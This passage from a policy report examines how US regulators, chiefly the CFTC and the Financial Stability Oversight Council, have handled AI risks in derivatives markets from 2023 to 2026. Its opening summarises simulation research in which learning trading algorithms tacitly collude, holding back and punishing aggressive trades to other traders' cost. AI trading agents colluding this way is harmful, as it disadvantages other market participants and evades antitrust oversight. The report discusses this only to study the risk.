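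The algorithms reached this outcome in two ways. Where there was little random trading, they could tell from the price whether someone had traded aggressively. They mostly held back, but after a large price move they all traded aggressively, which worked as a punishment. In markets with more random trading, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If aggressive trading went badly by chance, an algorithm could undervalue it and then try it too rarely to discover the mistake.

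Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while by the Wharton paper's own account there was none. The complaint about the word is fair, but other traders would lose out whatever the behavior is called. The word matters more in court, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. In 2018, Behnam had noted a similar obstacle in spoofing cases.

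This kind of collusion is a different danger from a sudden crash, since the algorithms profit by trading less. The simulations use a simple learning method, so they show that such collusion can arise but not how common it is among real trading firms.

### The Council after 2023

In June 2024, the Council held a conference on AI and financial stability. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary and the Council's chair, said there that vulnerabilities could arise if many market participants relied on the same data and models. She also mentioned opacity and concentration among suppliers. In its 2024 report that December, the Council described AI as both an opportunity and a risk that needed closer monitoring.

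The emphasis changed under her successor, Scott Bessent. The AI chapter of the Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) is titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability". In his opening letter, Bessent argued that stability depends on economic growth, which excessive regulation can hold back. He announced an AI working group that would look for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient, help agencies use AI, and identify "regulatory impediments" to its adoption by financial firms. The group would also monitor risks.

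The Council dropped its old list of vulnerabilities altogether, so the removal of AI is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems. In testimony published by the U.S. Treasury, Bessent said that earlier reports had described nearly every major market and financial sector as a vulnerability. FedScoop reported that he also raised the possibility of AI sandboxes, which Behnam had said his agency had limited legal power to pursue.

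The Council and the Treasury then began a series of meetings with financial and technology firms. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, the topics include governance, profitable uses, cybersecurity and AI's implications for financial stability. They had held four of these meetings by the time the Council met on 15 July 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that Council meeting mentions no recommendation on herding or shared models.

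Some members of Congress were worried about AI as an investment. A November 2025 letter from the office of Rep. Foster (2025) asked the Council to study how a rapid fall in the value of AI-related assets would affect the financial system. Such a fall could do damage even if traders didn't use AI.

### Who named which risk

Between late 2023 and early 2024, Behnam, CFTC staff and the Council all described risks from AI, but not the same ones.

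| Risk | Behnam, in speeches and testimony | CFTC staff, in the January 2024 request for comment | The Council, in its 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Not raised | Not listed by name | Not raised, though Gensler warned of it at the meeting |
| Shared suppliers | Warned about outside software providers, but not about AI suppliers | Asked about concentration | Raised mainly for cloud computing |
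| Opacity | Named, for both firms and regulators | Asked about explainability | Named, and discussed at length |
| Manipulation | Discussed mainly as something AI could help catch | Asked about manipulation and fraud | Not raised in the section on AI |
| Cyber threats | Discussed often, but not as a risk of AI | Asked how firms used AI in cybersecurity | Named |

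## Whether existing rules were enough

A broker that calculates margin with AI has the same duties to its customers as one that uses a spreadsheet. Nobody at the CFTC seems to have disputed this. The harder question was whether these duties, which apply to each firm separately, were enough to deal with AI or the agency needed new rules. In his last weeks as chairman, Behnam chose to start with the existing duties and keep watching. Commissioner Kristin Johnson wanted the agency to do more immediately. Caroline Pham, who ran the CFTC for most of 2025, withdrew its main proposal on outside technology suppliers. Her successor, Michael Selig, promised lighter regulation in general, but has since gone further than Behnam in suggesting that AI will need its own rules.

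### The staff advisory of 5 December 2024

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets*, CFTC staff (2024) told the firms they oversee that AI might eventually affect nearly every stage of a derivatives trade. They matched the uses they expected with existing duties.

| Firm | Possible use of AI | Existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Anticipating trades, to allocate computing capacity in advance | Keep the market competitive, open and efficient |
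| Exchange | Detecting abusive trading | Keep enough compliance staff and resources to watch the market |
| Clearinghouse | Finding cyber intrusions and updating old code | Safeguard its systems, even if a supplier provides the AI |
| Clearinghouse | Reviewing members' compliance and answering their questions | Apply its membership standards and monitor its credit exposure to members |
| Clearinghouse | Checking data and spotting failed trades before settlement | Settle on time |
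| Swap dealer | Calculating and collecting margin | Confirm that the system performs adequately |
| Fund operator | Updating disclosure documents and account statements | Meet every existing disclosure and reporting rule |
| Futures commission merchant | Accounting for customers' money | Keep that money separate from its own |

The advisory is not binding. Staff wrote that it created no new rules, did not replace a firm's own risk assessment, and did not necessarily represent the commissioners' views. The law firm K&L Gates likewise told clients in *CFTC staff takes a measured first step in artificial intelligence* that they had no new obligations.

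Staff had drawn on talks with firms and other regulators, and on the responses to their January request for comment, which numbered 26 according to K&L Gates. They had also reviewed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets*, a May 2024 report by a subcommittee of the agency's Technology Advisory Committee, an outside panel that Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero sponsored.

In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, Behnam (2024) called the advisory a "measured first step", because AI was changing quickly and firms were using more of it. He also called it typical of the CFTC's technology-neutral approach, which applies the same legal duties whatever technology a firm uses. He said staff would watch for risks that might call for new policy or rules. They planned to do this partly by raising AI in routine examinations, where they should learn more than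 they had from the public comments. But Behnam had less than seven weeks left as chairman, so any further action was up to his successors.

The advisory has two large gaps. It gives no example of AI that decides what to buy or sell, or that advises customers on their trades, although its audience includes trading advisers. It also does not discuss what happens when many firms depend on one AI supplier, even though staff had asked in January about concentration.

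### One exchange and its AI system

In a case close to an example in the advisory, an exchange buys a model that predicts bursts of trading, so that it can set aside computing capacity and send traders their confirmations faster. Before the exchange starts using the model, CFTC staff expect it to check that the change complies with the law and to update its policies and controls. If the change is material and could affect the reliability, security or capacity of its systems, the exchange must also give the staff advance notice.

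Once the model is running, the exchange's usual safeguards for automated systems apply. They cover seven areas, including information security, capacity planning, quality assurance and disaster recovery. The exchange has the same responsibilities whether it built the model or bought it.

Suppose the model learns that a few large firms cause most of the bursts, and starts favoring their messages. Everyone else gets their confirmations slightly later and may lose money on the next trade. The exchange may have broken its duty to run an open market, but the advisory offers little help in checking whether it has. The advisory contains no limit on delays, no measure of the model's accuracy and no test to run beforehand.

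The advisory therefore looks weak on two of Behnam's conditions for principles-based regulation, clear guidance and adequate ways to measure compliance. But it is easier to defend than the vague electronic trading rule he voted against in 2020, because the advisory was not binding and the agency could still write something more precise once it knew more.

### The withdrawn rule on outside suppliers

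The CFTC came closest to a binding rule on outside technology suppliers in December 2023, when the commissioners voted unanimously to propose an "operational resilience framework" for futures commission merchants and large swap traders. Behnam presented it to the House as part of the response to the cyberattack on the software supplier ION. Each firm would have needed three things:

- a program to keep its information and technology secure
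- a program to manage the risks of relying on third-party providers
- a plan for keeping the business running, and recovering, after a disaster or other emergency.

Firms would also have had to train staff, test their plans, keep records and report incidents. The proposal was not about AI, but a company that rented out an AI model would presumably have counted as a third-party provider. The advisory lists duties to safeguard automated systems for exchanges and clearinghouses but has no such heading for brokers, so the proposal would have added something new. But its guidance on managing third-party providers was non-binding, and its duties would have fallen on the brokers, with none for ION itself.

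The comment period closed on 1 April 2024, and Behnam left office without a final rule. The CFTC withdrew the proposal as of 8 September 2025, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The notice records a single vote, by Pham as acting chairman. *CFTC operational resilience rules have ‘no chance’ of revival* reports that Johnson had left five days earlier, after calling for the agency to revive the proposal.

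The reason given was that many of the firms belong to banking groups that already have resilience programs under other regulators' rules, and the CFTC wanted to reconsider how its own would fit with them. Behnam had anticipated this objection in March 2024, when he told the House that the agency aimed to avoid duplicating other regulators' work.

Overlap is a good reason to exempt firms that already follow equivalent rules, but a weaker reason to drop the whole proposal, because those rules cover many firms but not all. A broker unaffiliated with a bank may lack both a resilience program and the money to build its own technology, so it may depend more than most on outside suppliers. The CFTC said it would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in this area again.

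### When every firm complies

Even a final rule would have left a problem that no single firm can solve. For example, 40 brokers might rent the same AI model to calculate margin, each having checked the supplier's security and arranged a backup. If 30 of them had chosen the same backup company, and it could take on only five new customers at short notice, a failure at the main supplier would leave at least 25 brokers without a replacement. An examiner who visited all 40 might find nothing wrong, because each plan would work if the other brokers didn't need theirs on the same day.

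An error in the model could be harder to notice than an outage. If the model kept running but underestimated the risk of a sharp fall in prices, all 40 brokers would collect too little margin and might not notice until prices fell. Gensler worried about shared models in trading, and a similar worry applies to how brokers protect themselves.

A regulator needs combined information from all the firms to see the problem, such as a list of each firm's suppliers and backup suppliers. The CFTC could perhaps have built part of such a list from the records and incident reports that the resilience proposal called for. The agency would probably need new authority from Congress to make the supplier itself more reliable. Behnam had raised the question of new authority only about software suppliers in general.

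Johnson (2025) applied the argument to AI in *Commissioner Kristin Johnson’s Keynote Address at the University of Chicago Law School*. She said that outside suppliers might lack the compliance systems of the firms they serve, and that a failure at one supplier could spread to many financial firms and possibly threaten the whole system. She thought small and medium-sized firms were more exposed because they could not afford to develop the technology themselves. They might also adapt a model in ways its developers had not expected.

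### What Johnson wanted instead

Johnson supported the advisory but said the CFTC could take further steps immediately. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets* (2024), she asked for a task force on AI fraud, better information about how firms use AI, heavier penalties for using it to commit fraud, and a joint task force with other financial regulators. She also wanted more money for the staff who would supervise these markets.

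She described the advisory as a warning against "AI washing", which usually means exaggerating how much a product relies on AI. The advisory does not mention AI washing, though a footnote refers to the agency's earlier public warning about AI scams.

None of her proposals would have directly required an honest firm to change how it builds or uses AI. She said she wanted a principles-based framework that could keep up with the technology. She and Behnam therefore seem to have disagreed more about how quickly to act than about what kind of rules to write.

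The fraud proposals would have done little about shared suppliers. Heavier penalties for AI fraud also fit poorly with the technology-neutral approach that Johnson endorsed in the same statement. If someone cheats a thousand people with a fake video, the number of victims already seems a good reason for a large penalty, as it would if the fraudster had used the telephone. Johnson supported heavier penalties because AI has made convincing fakes cheap to produce, and she thought the penalties would deter people from making them.

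Better information and cooperation between regulators are more relevant to the 40 brokers. The CFTC cannot tell how many banks use the same supplier as the firms it regulates unless bank regulators share what they know. Johnson pointed out in Chicago that the Council's 2024 report also supported more joint work by agencies on AI's risks to the financial system.

### The case for waiting

The main argument for holding back was Behnam's worry that rules might not match how firms used AI. For instance, a rule requiring a particular test might suit a model that calculates margin but make no sense for one that answers customers' questions.

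Later events give this argument some support. The advisory's examples include chatbots but not AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions for a user. Less than two years later, Selig was giving speeches about "agentic finance". A detailed rule written in 2024 could easily have left out agents, but a general duty to keep customers' money separate applies to agents as well as chatbots.

Existing rules may also cover more than they seem to. In her Chicago speech, Johnson quoted the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, which had found AI's risks "strikingly similar to traditional financial risks". The board said regulators already had frameworks for judging concentration and dependence on outside companies, though new connections between firms might still emerge.

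Parts of the industry, and lawyers who spoke to Risk.net, thought the resilience proposal missed its target. But the industry did not oppose every rule. According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws duplicative and unnecessary proposed rulemakings*, the CFTC also called guidance on clearinghouses' plans for surviving a crisis or winding down "duplicative and not necessary". FIA, whose members would bear much of the cost if a plan failed, had wanted the agency to turn that guidance into formal requirements.

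Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, went further than most in the other direction, urging a CFTC advisory committee to encourage the government to let AI developers release their newest models as soon as possible, John Lothian News reported. He said this would reduce risks to markets, including hacking. Earlier release might help if defenders get better tools sooner, but attackers could use the same models. It also wouldn't address the risk of many firms relying on the same model.

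The lack of data is a better argument against detailed rules than against collecting data. The CFTC could require firms to report their main AI systems and suppliers without dictating how they use the technology, and the requirement would not go out of date when the models changed. Firms would have to do some paperwork and trust the agency with information they regard as confidential, but the CFTC would not learn much by waiting about which suppliers its firms share.

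### Policy under Selig

Selig took over in December 2025, and the next month he ordered a review of the agency's rules, which he argued had not kept up with innovation, according to FIA's *CFTC Chair pushes to 'future-proof' derivatives oversight* (2026). In his April statement to the House Agriculture Committee, *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig* (2026), he promised regulation "appropriately tailored to material risks, no more and no less". He did not mention AI in it, although he said he was upgrading the agency's surveillance tools.

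AI came up in the questions, as it had for Behnam two years earlier. Members asked how the CFTC could do its growing job with so many vacancies and Selig as its only commissioner. According to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026), he said the agency would not slow down and was using AI to offset some of the shortage. Basu (2026) reported in *Michael Selig Says CFTC Will Use AI To Filter Crypto Applications* that Selig said later that month that AI was helping the CFTC manage staffing cuts while it opened more investigations. The agency was also building tools to review crypto filings and filter out weak applications.

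Behnam also wanted AI to stretch a small budget, but he paired it with training and recruitment. Selig's plan is riskier if the AI replaces the people who would check its work. The 2024 advisory reminded exchanges that used AI for surveillance to keep enough compliance staff, and the same advice seems sensible for the CFTC. The published claims about more investigations do not show whether the AI finds cases that staff would have missed, or how many false leads it produces.

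In May 2026, Selig also said the CFTC might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it oversees, according to *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026). WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he expected a wave of products that would let people develop trading strategies or get financial advice by chatting with an AI, and thought these would need guardrails. The 2024 advisory gave no examples of these uses.

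With one commissioner, the CFTC could adopt such a rule quickly, but it would have nobody to publish a dissent, as Behnam did twice in 2020.

The CFTC gathered opinions for much of 2026. Its new Innovation Advisory Committee discussed AI at its first meeting on 20 August. Selig said at the meeting that he would have staff quickly propose crypto rules under the agency's existing powers if Congress failed to pass a crypto bill, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). The CFTC (2026) then announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technology. Selig opened the first, on "Super Intelligence", on 28 October, according to Targeted News Service.

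According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, Selig promised an approach that would take account of the risks and asked the industry how the CFTC should address AI in derivatives markets. That suggests he had not yet settled on a rule. The CFTC (2024) press release announcing the staff advisory carries no notice of withdrawal, so the advisory apparently still stands. Even if the agency withdrew it, firms would still have the duties it describes, because those come from the law and the CFTC's regulations.
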